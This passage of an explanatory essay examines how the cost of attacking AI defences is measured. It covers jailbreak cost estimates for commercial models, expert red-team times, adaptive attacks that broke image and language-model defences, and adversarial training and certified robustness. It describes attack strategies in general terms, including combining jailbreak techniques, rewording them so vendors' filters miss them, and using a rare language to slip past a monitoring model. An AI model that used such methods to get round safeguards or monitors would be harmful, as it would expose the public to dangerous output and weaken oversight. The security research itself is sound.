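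The ratio also leaves out the starting cost. Suppose a defence raises the cost of one attack from 1 dollar to 10 and of another from 20 dollars to 40. The attacker will use the 10-dollar attack, even though the defence worked better against it. To predict what attackers will do, a defender needs the cost per success of every attack in the same unit, but the TRACE tests counted turns for some attacks and attempts or search rounds for others.

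A defender can also get a high ratio by making the model refuse too much. Miah and colleagues trained a second version of TRACE with a simpler reward and without examples of sensitive but harmless conversations. One of the seven attacks succeeded against this version on 0.8 percent of requests, compared with 20.8 percent for the full version. But it refused 36.7 percent of the harmless prompts in a test of over-refusal, while the full version refused 7.0 percent. Anyone who reports a cost ratio should therefore also report how often the model refuses honest users.

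### Money

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimated the dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each of four of the best-known commercial models in the summer of 2026. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75 percent of the harmful requests in one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

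The team began with 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them from published papers, code repositories and online forums. They rewrote the techniques because vendors tend to block the exact wording of well-known prompts. Twenty-three of the techniques carry the harmful request itself, and the others add to it, change its form or follow it up with a second message. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. For each model, the team tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that one experienced red-teamer (a person who attacks systems to find their weaknesses) had assembled by hand.

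The team tested combinations in three rounds because running every one on all 360 harmful requests would have been too expensive. A combination first had to work on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on at least 12 of another 24, and finally on 75 percent of all 72 requests in the domain. Automated judges scored whether each reply was compliant, relevant and specific enough to be harmful.

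| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200, if one exists |

Expertise made a large difference for the two weaker models. About 6 percent of the random combinations were universal against Grok 4.5, compared with 77 percent of the expert's. But the expert mostly did well in the same domains as the random search, which suggests that the expert was exploiting the same weaknesses more efficiently. The expert did not tailor the combinations to any one model, so someone who concentrated on a single model could presumably do better.

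The figures of 58 and 278 dollars are averages, calculated by dividing the money spent on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. A real attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for an attacker who tests each combination on eight requests, checks the promising ones on about 100, and stops at the first that passes. This second estimate also accounts for near-duplicates, since ten versions of one trick are a smaller weakness than ten different tricks. The estimated cost is 102 to 206 dollars for Grok 4.5 and 307 to 581 dollars for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. These ranges exclude biology, where no combination was universal against either model.

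The measured cost of an attack can vary greatly with the method used to calculate it. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports an average cost of 24 dollars per jailbreak found for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain. The estimated cost for an attacker who stops at the first success is 206 dollars, almost nine times as much. The order of the models stayed the same under every setting the team tried, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any single price.

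These prices cover only the fees for using the models. They assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they leave out the labour of collecting the techniques and writing the program that combines them. They also leave out the risk of losing accounts. Because the estimate multiplies the number of queries by the vendor's price, a company that doubled its fees would double the measured cost of attacking its model without making the model any safer.

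Another error probably makes the two weaker models look better than they are. On 600 replies labelled by humans, the automated judges wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of the harmless ones and missed 23.6 percent of the real jailbreaks. If such misses were spread evenly, a combination that worked on 90 percent of requests would score about 69 percent, below the 75 percent threshold. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may have produced more jailbreaks than they counted, but do not think this affects the comparison between models.

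### Estimating a cost when no attack succeeds

Dividing the money spent by the number of jailbreaks found is impossible when that number is zero. For these cases, Timm and colleagues use a statistical bound known as the rule of three. Suppose that a share s of all possible combinations would work. The chance that n random combinations all fail is

(1 − s)ⁿ ≈ e^(−ns)

If a share s of combinations work, the chance that n random tests all fail drops to 5 percent when ns is about 3. After n failures and no successes, a tester can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 3 in n combinations work. After 1,000 failures, that means a share below 0.3 percent, so an attacker who picks combinations at random should expect to test at least 333 to find one that works. Multiplying that number by the cost of testing one combination gives the attacker's minimum expected cost.

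The bound applies only to random search among combinations of these 67 techniques, not to attacks that use other techniques or to searches that learn from their failures. Timm and colleagues also report the same cost, 14,200 dollars, for both models in all five domains, and again for an attacker who skips the quick first test. Their formula depends on the price of a query and the number of queries per combination, which probably differ between these cases. The figure therefore looks more like a common cut-off than a separate estimate for each model, and it cannot show which model is harder to break.

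FAR.AI published the results alongside its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, under which developers should ensure that no known or easily discovered version of these jailbreaks reliably works in the five domains. The standard relies on defences that several developers already use in their products, so a model that fails it is open to attacks that competitors have learned to stop. Passing is much weaker evidence of a model's security, and Timm and colleagues say that it does not guarantee a secure model.

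### Expert time

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, often measures how long its specialists need to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems that came out six months apart. The specialists needed 10 minutes to get harmful biological information from the earlier system and more than 7 hours to get it from the later one, a roughly 40-fold increase.

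They broke the earlier system in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public, whereas the 7 hours for the later system include the time they needed to invent a new one. The improvement is still real, because the developer had closed off the known methods, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer than 7 hours to develop a similar attack.

Expert time also varies widely between models of the same age. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his work leading the institute's red team, Davies said that experts took about 30 minutes to break recent models from some companies and about 5 hours to break those from others. The subject of the request mattered even more. One model took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. Companies had concentrated their defences on a narrow set of dangerous biological requests. This difference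 helps explain how a company can truthfully report thousands of hours of failed attacks while users post jailbreaks of the same model on social media.

Open-weight models are among the quickest to break, since an attacker can switch off any filters around the model and remove its trained refusals. The institute found that they took about as little time to break as poorly defended closed models.

The institute found only a weak link between a model's capability and its resistance to attack, although more capable models might be expected to recognise harmful requests better. Using data from a public competition that it ran with the security company Gray Swan, it compared each model's score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with the average success rate of attacks against it. The R² was 0.097, so differences in capability accounted for less than 10 percent of the variation in robustness.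 Davies said the slightly positive trend was far too weak to explain a 40-fold improvement. He attributed most of the progress to deliberate investment, such as separate classifiers that detect harmful exchanges.

A more capable model can be easier to attack. If it understands a rare language or a code that the model monitoring it does not, the attacker can use it to get past the monitor. In FAR.AI's tests, the newer Grok 4.5 was also no safer overall than Grok 4.3. It had none of the universal biological jailbreaks that the expert had found in Grok 4.3, but it had at least as many universal jailbreaks in each of the other four domains.

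Expert time is, as Davies puts it, "a pretty rough metric". Each figure comes from one team's search on one model, and with different luck the same team might have taken more or less time. The specialists also learn from each model they break, so the hours may understate how much a later model has improved. The institute does not name the models in these comparisons, so nobody else can repeat the measurement.

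The institute measures how much of a skilled person's time an attack on a well-defended model takes. This time is often the scarce resource in a new attack, and measures based on computing power and model fees leave it out.

### Passing fixed tests and failing against experts

Measurements of similar models can differ widely, as those of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol show. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the model's safeguards as the company's strongest up to then. A couple of months later, FAR.AI ran its 1,500 combinations on the model and found no universal jailbreak in any of the five domains. AISI's specialists had already found one for cyber misuse after six hours. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that this jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including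 those in which the model carries out a task over many steps.

OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. The results of the two tests may therefore differ partly because the system changed between them.

The results for GPT-5.6 were similar. Penligent, a security vendor, says OpenAI's system card states that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The jailbroken model seemed to do about as well as usual on public tests of hacking skill. OpenAI said it had reproduced and mitigated the attacks AISI reported, and AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones. FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in mid-July and found nothing.

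Both sets of results can be right, because the two groups attacked in different ways. FAR.AI fixed its combinations in advance and sent the same ones to every model. A few included a scripted second message, but none adapted to the model's replies. Timm and colleagues left out what they call dynamic attacks, which repeatedly query a model and use its responses to improve the next attempt. They note that fixed attacks tend to stop making progress against the best-defended models, and that dynamic attacks can be particularly effective against those models. They excluded dynamic attacks because a separate search for each model and request would have cost too much at the scale of their tests.

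The Indian Express describes four AISI specialists trying to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot that kept refusing. They used their own program to send it thousands of automated prompts, and eventually it gave them a detailed recipe. When the specialists notice that one wording gets a little further than another, they can build on it, which a random search can't do.

The fixed techniques are also mostly public, so a developer can collect them, train filters on them and block whole families of them at once. The developer has less chance to prepare for a method that a specialist invents during the test. The tasks also differed, because FAR.AI scored written replies in a chat, while AISI's cyber tests included models working through longer tasks, which gives an attacker more places to intervene.

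The 14,200 dollars should not be read as the price of breaking GPT-5.5, as a rough calculation shows. The Indian Express reports that AISI pays staff below the senior leadership up to 145,000 pounds a year, or about 195,000 dollars. That is roughly 100 dollars an hour, so six hours of one specialist's time cost about 600 dollars. Even four people working on the attack throughout would cost about 2,400 dollars, plus the fees for their queries. But few people have the skill to do this work, and an attacker without it would need to spend years acquiring it or find someone willing to sell it.

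Neither figure includes the risk of getting caught. AISI works with the companies and reports its findings to them, so its staff do not need to hide their work. A criminal who sent thousands of suspicious prompts from a monitored account might lose it long before the six hours were over.

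## Why some defences only appear costly to beat

The measured cost of beating a defence depends on which attacks the tester tries. Suppose a company adds a filter to its model and tests it with three published jailbreaks, which now cost at least 5,000 dollars per success. The company may announce that breaking its model costs 5,000 dollars, but an attacker who studies the filter may find a new method that costs 40 dollars. A real attacker uses the cheapest attack that works, which is often an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence.

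The true cost of beating a defence is the minimum cost over every attack that works, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Let U be the cost of the cheapest successful attack so far, and let L be a cost below which somebody has proved that no attack can succeed. Then

L ≤ true cost ≤ U

More testing can lower the upper bound on an attacker's cost, but it can't raise the lower bound, because a failed attack doesn't rule out other attacks. Carlini and Wagner (2016) drew the same distinction for adversarial examples in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, where the bounds are on how much the attacker must change an image. They noted that lower bounds were much harder to prove than attacks were to produce. Certified defences now come with such proofs, mostly for small changes to images. Most other defences have only an upper bound.

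### Defensive distillation

The history of one early defence shows how far U can fall. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed training an image classifier twice. A classifier computes a score zᵢ for each possible label and turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

Raising the temperature, T, makes a network's output probabilities more even. The developer trains one network at a high temperature, such as 100, and records the probabilities it gives for each training image. The developer then trains a second network of the same design to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature, and sets T back to 1 when using it.

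Papernot and colleagues hoped the second network would react less sharply to small changes. In their tests on handwritten digits, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89 to 0.45 percent, and the average minimum number of pixels an attacker had to change rose by 790 percent. Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (July 2016) that the defence also stopped another existing attack, the fast gradient sign method.

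That same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, made small changes to the first attack and got the network to give 96.4 percent of digit images the wrong label they chose. The original attack had failed because of a rounding error. A network trained at T = 100 learns scores about 100 times larger than usual. At T = 1, these scores push the probabilities so close to 0 or 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, which leaves the attack nothing to follow. Carlini and Wagner scaled the scores back down. They also found that the attack could search single pixels instead of pairs, which made the search 768 times more efficient than in the attack the defence had stopped.

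A month later, Carlini and Wagner presented three new attacks that succeeded on every image they tried against distilled networks. One of them changed 19 pixels of a digit on average, compared with 16 on an ordinary network. By this measure, distillation made the attacker change about 19 percent more pixels, not 790 percent. No attack took longer than a few minutes per image. The fast gradient sign method still failed after the same rescaling, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. Papernot and McDaniel's result was therefore correct for the attack it concerned, but attackers could use others that worked.

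### Hidden gradients

Distillation hid the gradient but did not remove the inputs that fool the model. The attacker is like a walker in fog who tries to reach a hilltop by feeling which way the ground rises. If someone cuts the hillside into wide, flat terraces, the walker feels level ground in every direction and stops. The hilltop is still there, and anyone with a rough map can walk to it.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that many defences only obscure the gradient an attacker uses to decide how to alter an image. Some convert the image in abrupt steps, which leaves no gradient to follow. Others add randomness, so a single measurement of the gradient misleads the attacker. A third group runs the input through so many repeated computations that the gradient shrinks to nothing or becomes enormous. In each case the researchers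 found a way to estimate a usable gradient.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations that were said, without proof, to withstand white-box attackers. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and the paper's attacks beat six of these completely and one partially. The other two used forms of adversarial training, and the claims made for them held up.

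One of the defeated defences randomly resized each image and added a border. Its developers had dismissed a stronger attack, which would account for many random choices at once, as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack and reduced the model's accuracy from 32.8 percent to zero. Another defence replaced each pixel's brightness with a row of yes-or-no values and combined this with adversarial training. Its developers reported 80 percent accuracy under attack, but the new attack reduced it to 30 percent. Adversarial training alone kept accuracy at about 47 percent. Adding the pixel encoding had made the defence weaker, because the practice attacks used in training became so weak that the model learned little from them.

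A tester can often spot a hidden gradient without inventing a new attack. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so it is a warning sign if the black-box attack works better. Another is an attack that fails even when it may change the image without limit, since an attacker with that freedom could replace the whole image.

### Adaptive tests that also failed

Developers responded to these defeats by trying adaptive attacks on their own defences. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The team then examined thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, chosen to cover different ideas, and reduced the accuracy of all thirteen to substantially below what their developers had claimed.

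Some developers had reused an adaptive attack from an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one. Others had built attacks too complicated to work. For example, one defence rejected any image that seemed suspicious on either of two checks. Its developers tested it with an attack that pursued four goals at once and probably neglected three of them. Their code also left out a standard step. Two versions of the basic attack that normally perform within a few points of each other had succeeded 8.5 and 32 percent of the time, which was a clue that the test was flawed. Tramèr and colleagues used a simpler attack that reduced the classifier's accuracy on small photographs to zero, and the defence detected none of the altered images.

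The attacks by Tramèr and colleagues were consistently simpler than the ones the developers had tried, and they used only known tools. But someone had to study the particular defence for each attack. AutoAttack, the best automated testing program at the time, covered four of the same defences and only partly beat two that the team broke completely. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive testing cannot be automated. They also point out that for any given attack, one can build a weak defence that stops it. A developer who keeps adjusting a defence until it passes a standard set of attacks may end up with such a weak defence.

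### Twelve defences for language models

Many developers of language model defences went back to testing against fixed lists of old prompts. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve such defences with attacks that adapted after each failure. The developers of most of the twelve had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attack |
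|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimised to block jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against prompt injections | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against prompt injections | 96% |
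| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Separate detectors that flag suspicious text | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Another such detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model repeating a secret key | Beaten in every case |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for AI assistants, had succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time against the first two defences. The defences that rely on training had a weakness similar to that of the image classifiers trained on weak attacks, because they learned to resist the examples they had seen.

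Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of tasks and defences, the contestants collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time. The contest shows that successful attacks exist, but a typical attacker does not have 500 people working in parallel. The tests of detectors also favoured the attacker, because the attack program received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which a real service might not reveal. However, the team checked every success by hand, so lenient automated judges do not explain the results.

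These results refute the original claims but don't measure how much time or money the attacks took. Nasr and colleagues say they wanted to know whether each defence worked, not how hard it was to break. A defence they beat 95 percent of the time may still have added a few hours or a few hundred dollars to an attack.

### Whether to limit the attacker's budget

Athalye and colleagues argue that it is "not meaningful" to restrict an attacker's computing power artificially. If one defence takes one second to break and another takes ten, they consider the two equally robust. Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers plenty of computing power. They accept that a defence can rely on being computationally hard to break, as encryption does, but only if breaking it would take more computing power than current technology can provide, not just 24 hours on a cluster of GPUs.

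Ehghaghi and colleagues, who measured jailbreaks by computing power, reply that real attackers have finite budgets and want a return on what they spend. They argue that making attacks expensive could protect a model, just as making them fail more often could. They attribute the misleading results that Nasr and colleagues exposed mainly to incomplete accounting of costs. That does not seem to be the main cause, because even a complete account of the original attack's costs against distillation would have missed the more efficient attack that beat the defence.

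Athalye and colleagues are surely right about their own example, since ten seconds of computing cost less than a cent. But their position is too broad as a general rule, because an attacker who must pay again for each attack stops making a profit once an attack costs more than it gains on average.

In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) object more to the free access that this style of testing gives attackers. They examine a published attack in which a hospital employee hides improper requests for patient records from a detector. The original attack requires full access to the detector. A version that needs only partial knowledge still requires about 24,700 of the roughly 82,500 record requests made in a week, whereas a doctor who saw 20 patients a day would observe about 140. Anyone with enough access to collect the rest could probably bypass the detector.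 Eykholt and colleagues argue that researchers demand near-perfect defences while accepting implausible attacks, and that this has held back useful defences.

People disagree partly because they test defences for different purposes. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists several, including protecting against a real adversary and measuring the gap between machine and human perception. Setting a budget for the attacker makes sense for the first purpose but has little relevance to the second.

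For security, both sides can be right if the tester caps what the attacker spends but not what the attacker knows or which method they use. The tester would then report the highest success rate that any attack achieves within a given budget. Ehghaghi and colleagues plot attack success against computing power, and their curves could show this if somebody added adaptive attacks. Knowledge should not be capped because an attacker can learn how a defence works by reading a paper, and in tests of MELON, full knowledge of the defence raised the success rate from 76 to 95 percent.

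A cap on queries or access is reasonable when the system enforces it. A hospital can restrict who reads its access records, and a vendor can close an account after repeated suspicious requests, though the tester should check whether an attacker can open another. The tester also has to search seriously for attacks, because failing to find one in two days is little basis for saying that an attacker with two months would fail.

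### Problems that are hard to define

Such a search is harder for language models than for image classifiers, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. Researchers who attacked image classifiers could agree on a rule, such as changing no pixel by more than 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, and count the wrong labels. A jailbreak can be any text, and nobody has a formal definition of a harmful reply. Testers therefore often rely on a model to judge the replies. A defence that filters replies with a similar model can score almost perfectly while missing the same harmful replies as the judge. Vendors also change closed models without notice, so other researchers often cannot repeat a test.

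Rando and colleagues consider the objection that newer models are demonstrably harder to attack. They answer that developers may have made ordinary attacks harder while barely improving protection against the worst ones. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute took roughly 40 times as long to break a newer model, which is some evidence against this answer because they adapt their attacks to each model. But they still broke it, and the time they took is only an upper limit on the time an attack needs.

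Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers who want scientific understanding work on narrower, well-defined problems. For example, they mention studying jailbreaks that can add only a fixed-length prefix. Different teams could then compare their results properly. However, the measured cost would not apply to a real attacker, who could write something longer.

### What a claim of high attack cost should disclose

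Athalye and colleagues ask developers to make claims specific enough for others to test. Their model claim for an image classifier gives its accuracy, the largest change the attacker may make and the attacker's access, all in one sentence. A claim about cost needs more detail. An invented example might read:

"Two specialists with our source code spent three weeks attacking the finished filter. Their cheapest attack succeeds on 60 percent of harmful requests and costs about 90 dollars per success, excluding the three weeks. The filter wrongly blocks 2 percent of honest requests."

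The three weeks appear separately because only the first attacker has to spend them. The developer should test the finished filter, since any later change to it calls for a new adaptive test. The developer should also say that 90 dollars is an upper limit, and give outsiders the code or access they need to look for a cheaper attack.

If the specialists find no successful attack, the developer should report what they tried, how much they spent and why they think each attempt failed. Carlini and Wagner gave this advice after breaking distillation, which had resisted earlier attacks for a superficial reason. A low success rate on a public set of old attacks can't replace such a report. Nasr and colleagues found that defences whose developers reported only those results were often among the easiest to break.

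## Making the model itself harder to fool

Adversarial training is one of the few defences whose claims have held up against adaptive attacks. The developer attacks the model throughout its training and teaches it to give the right answer anyway. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as

min_θ E₍x,y₎ [ max_{δ∈S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

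Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for an image and y for its correct label. The loss L grows as the model's answer gets worse, and E is the average over all images. S is the set of changes an attacker may make, and δ is one of them. The inner max finds the change to each image that raises the loss the most. The outer min is a search for parameters that keep this worst-case loss small on average.

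Mądry and colleagues applied the formula to CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their attacker could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Training went as follows:

1. Start from a random allowed change to the image.
2. Compute the gradient and move every colour value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Pull back any value that is now more than 8 away from the original.
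4. Take seven such steps in all.
5. Adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the altered image, and go on to the next images.

A search this short may miss the worst change. The team checked by restarting a similar search from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and got very similar losses each time. They conjectured that no attacker using gradients would do much better. Their strongest attack reduced the model's accuracy to 45.8 percent, down from 87.3 percent on unaltered images. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, now lists the model at 44.04 percent under a tougher set of attacks, so the team's original figure was nearly right.

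The practice attack has to be strong. A network trained against an attack that took a single large step, instead of several small ones, learned to handle that attack but had no resistance to the longer search. The network also has to be large, because small ones failed to learn the task and put every image in the same class.

The attacker's access made a big difference. Attacks prepared on a separately trained copy with the same defence left the model with 64.2 percent accuracy, and attacks prepared on an undefended copy left it with 86 percent. An attacker who cannot read the parameters therefore does much better with an adversarially trained copy, and making one adds to the one-time cost F.

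### Robust accuracy and its price

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly after the attacker has made the worst allowed change they can find. In a copy of RobustBench from 2 April 2026, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 73.71 percent, by a classifier with an ordinary accuracy of 93.68 percent. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) introduced that classifier, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranked it first. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench in early April was 42.66 percent.

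A model's robust accuracy can fall when somebody finds a better attack. The second-place classifier on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard scored 75.28 percent on AutoAttack, the leaderboard's automated test, but only 73.10 percent against a stronger attack. Another classifier's score dropped from 71.28 to 64.20 percent.

Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training. With a ten-step attack, each training step takes about nine times as much, according to Bartoldson and colleagues. They trained their best model, which only sorts tiny images into ten classes, on 300 million synthetic images. This took more than 10²¹ operations, which would keep one data-centre GPU running at full speed for over five weeks. That is at least a fortieth of the computation they estimate for the 7-billion-parameter Llama language model.

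More computation will not make the model much harder to fool. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on different amounts and qualities of data, and fitted a curve that levels off at about 90 percent robust accuracy, even with unlimited perfect data. They estimate that reaching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 GPUs. In a small study, people also scored about 90 percent on the altered images, because roughly a tenth of them no longer looked like what the label said. That last tenth is a fault in the test, but the gap between 74 and 90 percent is a weakness in the models, and closing it will take better training methods.

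Developers seldom report how an undefended version of their model performs, so the loss of ordinary accuracy is easy to overlook. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with undefended ones of the same or a similar network design. The average loss was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, and 8.5 points on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. About half of the comparisons use a similar design because Bunzel had no figure for the exact one. Without these, the CIFAR-100 loss shrinks to 14 points and the others hardly change.

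These averages include many old models. The leading defended CIFAR-10 classifier is 5.8 points less accurate than the best undefended one, which reaches 99.5 percent. Under the break-even rule of Samsinger and colleagues, losing 5.8 points to gain 73.7 under attack is worthwhile once attackers alter about 7 percent of inputs, compared with about 17 percent for the older model discussed earlier. If a successful attack does the owner ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the threshold drops to about 0.8 percent. Adversarial training has become more worthwhile, though mainly for owners who expect to lose a lot from each attack.

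The added effort for the attacker is harder to estimate. A small change still works on about a quarter of the images, and on the others the attacker can try a larger change or a different kind. A model that Mądry and colleagues trained to read handwritten digits resisted changes up to the size it had seen in training, but its accuracy dropped sharply when the changes were slightly larger. The defense therefore adds a lot of work for an attacker who must keep the change invisible, but almost none for one who can make a visible change, such as putting a sticker on a road sign.

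### Randomised smoothing

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) prove that a simple method resists every change to an image below a certain size. The model's owner makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, runs an ordinary classifier on all of them, and takes the most common label as the answer. The noise follows a bell curve, and σ sets its strength.

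Suppose the classifier gives the most common label with probability pA and the runner-up with probability pB. The answer then stays the same for every change to the image that is shorter than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares over all colour values, on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. It is 0 for a probability of 0.5, about 1.28 for 0.9 and about −1.28 for 0.1. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1,

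R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

The proof works because the noise is much larger than the attacker's change. Changing the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, but the old and new clouds overlap so much that the shares of the labels can't move far. With two labels and a change of length r, the top label's share falls in the worst case to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ)

where Φ is the reverse of Φ⁻¹. In the example, a change of length 0.3 can bring the share down from 90 to 75 percent at most, so the answer stands. At 0.64 the share can reach 50 percent, and the answer may flip.

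The proof holds regardless of how the classifier works or how clever the attacker is. Even unlimited computing power doesn't help, because no successful attack exists within the radius. This gives the defender a true lower bound on the size of the change an attack requires, though not on the money it costs.

However, the protected changes are small. Within a length of 0.64, an attacker can change a single colour value by 163 steps out of 255, or change all 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph equally, by less than half a step each. The RobustBench attack for ImageNet is allowed to move every value by 4 steps, which can add up to a length of about 6.1, more than nine times the radius in the example. Rotating the picture or covering part of it usually makes a change far longer than that.

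The guarantee also covers only the stability of the answer, which may be wrong. Nobody can compute pA and pB exactly for a neural network, so the owner has to estimate them from samples and accept a small chance that a certificate is false. Each noisy copy requires another run of the classifier, so with 1,000 copies per image, the service needs 1,000 times the computation whether the image comes from an honest user or an attacker.

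Cohen and colleagues chose the best noise level on ImageNet for each length of change:

| Length of change | Ordinary accuracy | Correct and certified | Noise σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

More noise protects against larger changes but makes the pictures harder to recognise. Other methods that provide proofs also reduce accuracy on unaltered images. One CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24 percent, but it labels only 44.73 percent of unaltered images correctly.

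### Training language models to resist attacks

Adversarial training is harder to apply to language models than to image models. An attacker can change a pixel's colour value slightly but can only swap one token for another, which makes the worst change harder to find. Choosing the set S of allowed changes is a bigger problem, because a jailbreak can be any text and the developer has to guess which kinds to train on.

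Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested what happens when the guess is slightly wrong. They turned language models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters into classifiers for tasks such as recognising spam. Their main attack used gradients to find ten tokens that made the model misclassify a text when added to its end. In each round of adversarial training, they attacked 200 more texts and trained the model on a mixture of altered and ordinary texts.

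On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90 percent to below 20 percent, and further rounds brought it below 5 percent. Unlike image classifiers, these models usually kept or improved their accuracy on ordinary inputs.

Howe and colleagues then changed only where the attacker inserts the tokens. When the tokens were inserted 90 percent of the way through the text, the large models kept most of their resistance, but smaller ones improved much more slowly with training. When the tokens were inserted at the beginning, no model reliably resisted. The team ran that test only once per model, and attacks at the beginning take considerably more computation. Even so, an attacker who knows where the training attacks put their tokens can avoid most of the defence by choosing another place.

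The chat-model defences described earlier had similar gaps. StruQ and MetaSecAlign failed against nearly all the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues. Extra safety training on Qwen3-4B made one attack need more resources but helped another.

Circuit Breakers, which Nasr and colleagues also tested, is designed to work without the developer having to guess the attacks. Every successful jailbreak ends with the model producing harmful text, however the attacker words the request. The method therefore changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The developer runs harmful exchanges through the model and trains it until its activations no longer resemble the original model's, while keeping its activations on harmless exchanges the same. A model that has started to comply with a harmful request should then produce nonsense.

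This idea is sensible because it targets the one thing all jailbreaks have in common. But adaptive attacks still beat it every time, though perhaps with more effort than before.

Developers can also run the adversarial search on the activations instead of the text. Activations vary smoothly, so the search can follow a gradient more easily. Howe and colleagues say that this finds attacks to train on with less computation than their own search, and that it could improve the defender's position.

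### When attacker and defender both spend more

Howe and colleagues also asked who gains when both sides increase their computing power. For each model size, they measured how much computation an attacker needs for a 2 percent success rate on the spam task after different amounts of adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the points lie roughly on a line, so

attack compute ≈ k × (defence compute)^s

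where k is a constant and s is the slope of the line. With a slope of 1, doubling the defence would double the cost of the attack. The slope was below 1 for every model size. If it were 0.5, to take an invented value, a defender who spent 100 times as much on training would raise the attacker's cost only tenfold. When both sides double their spending, the attacker gains.

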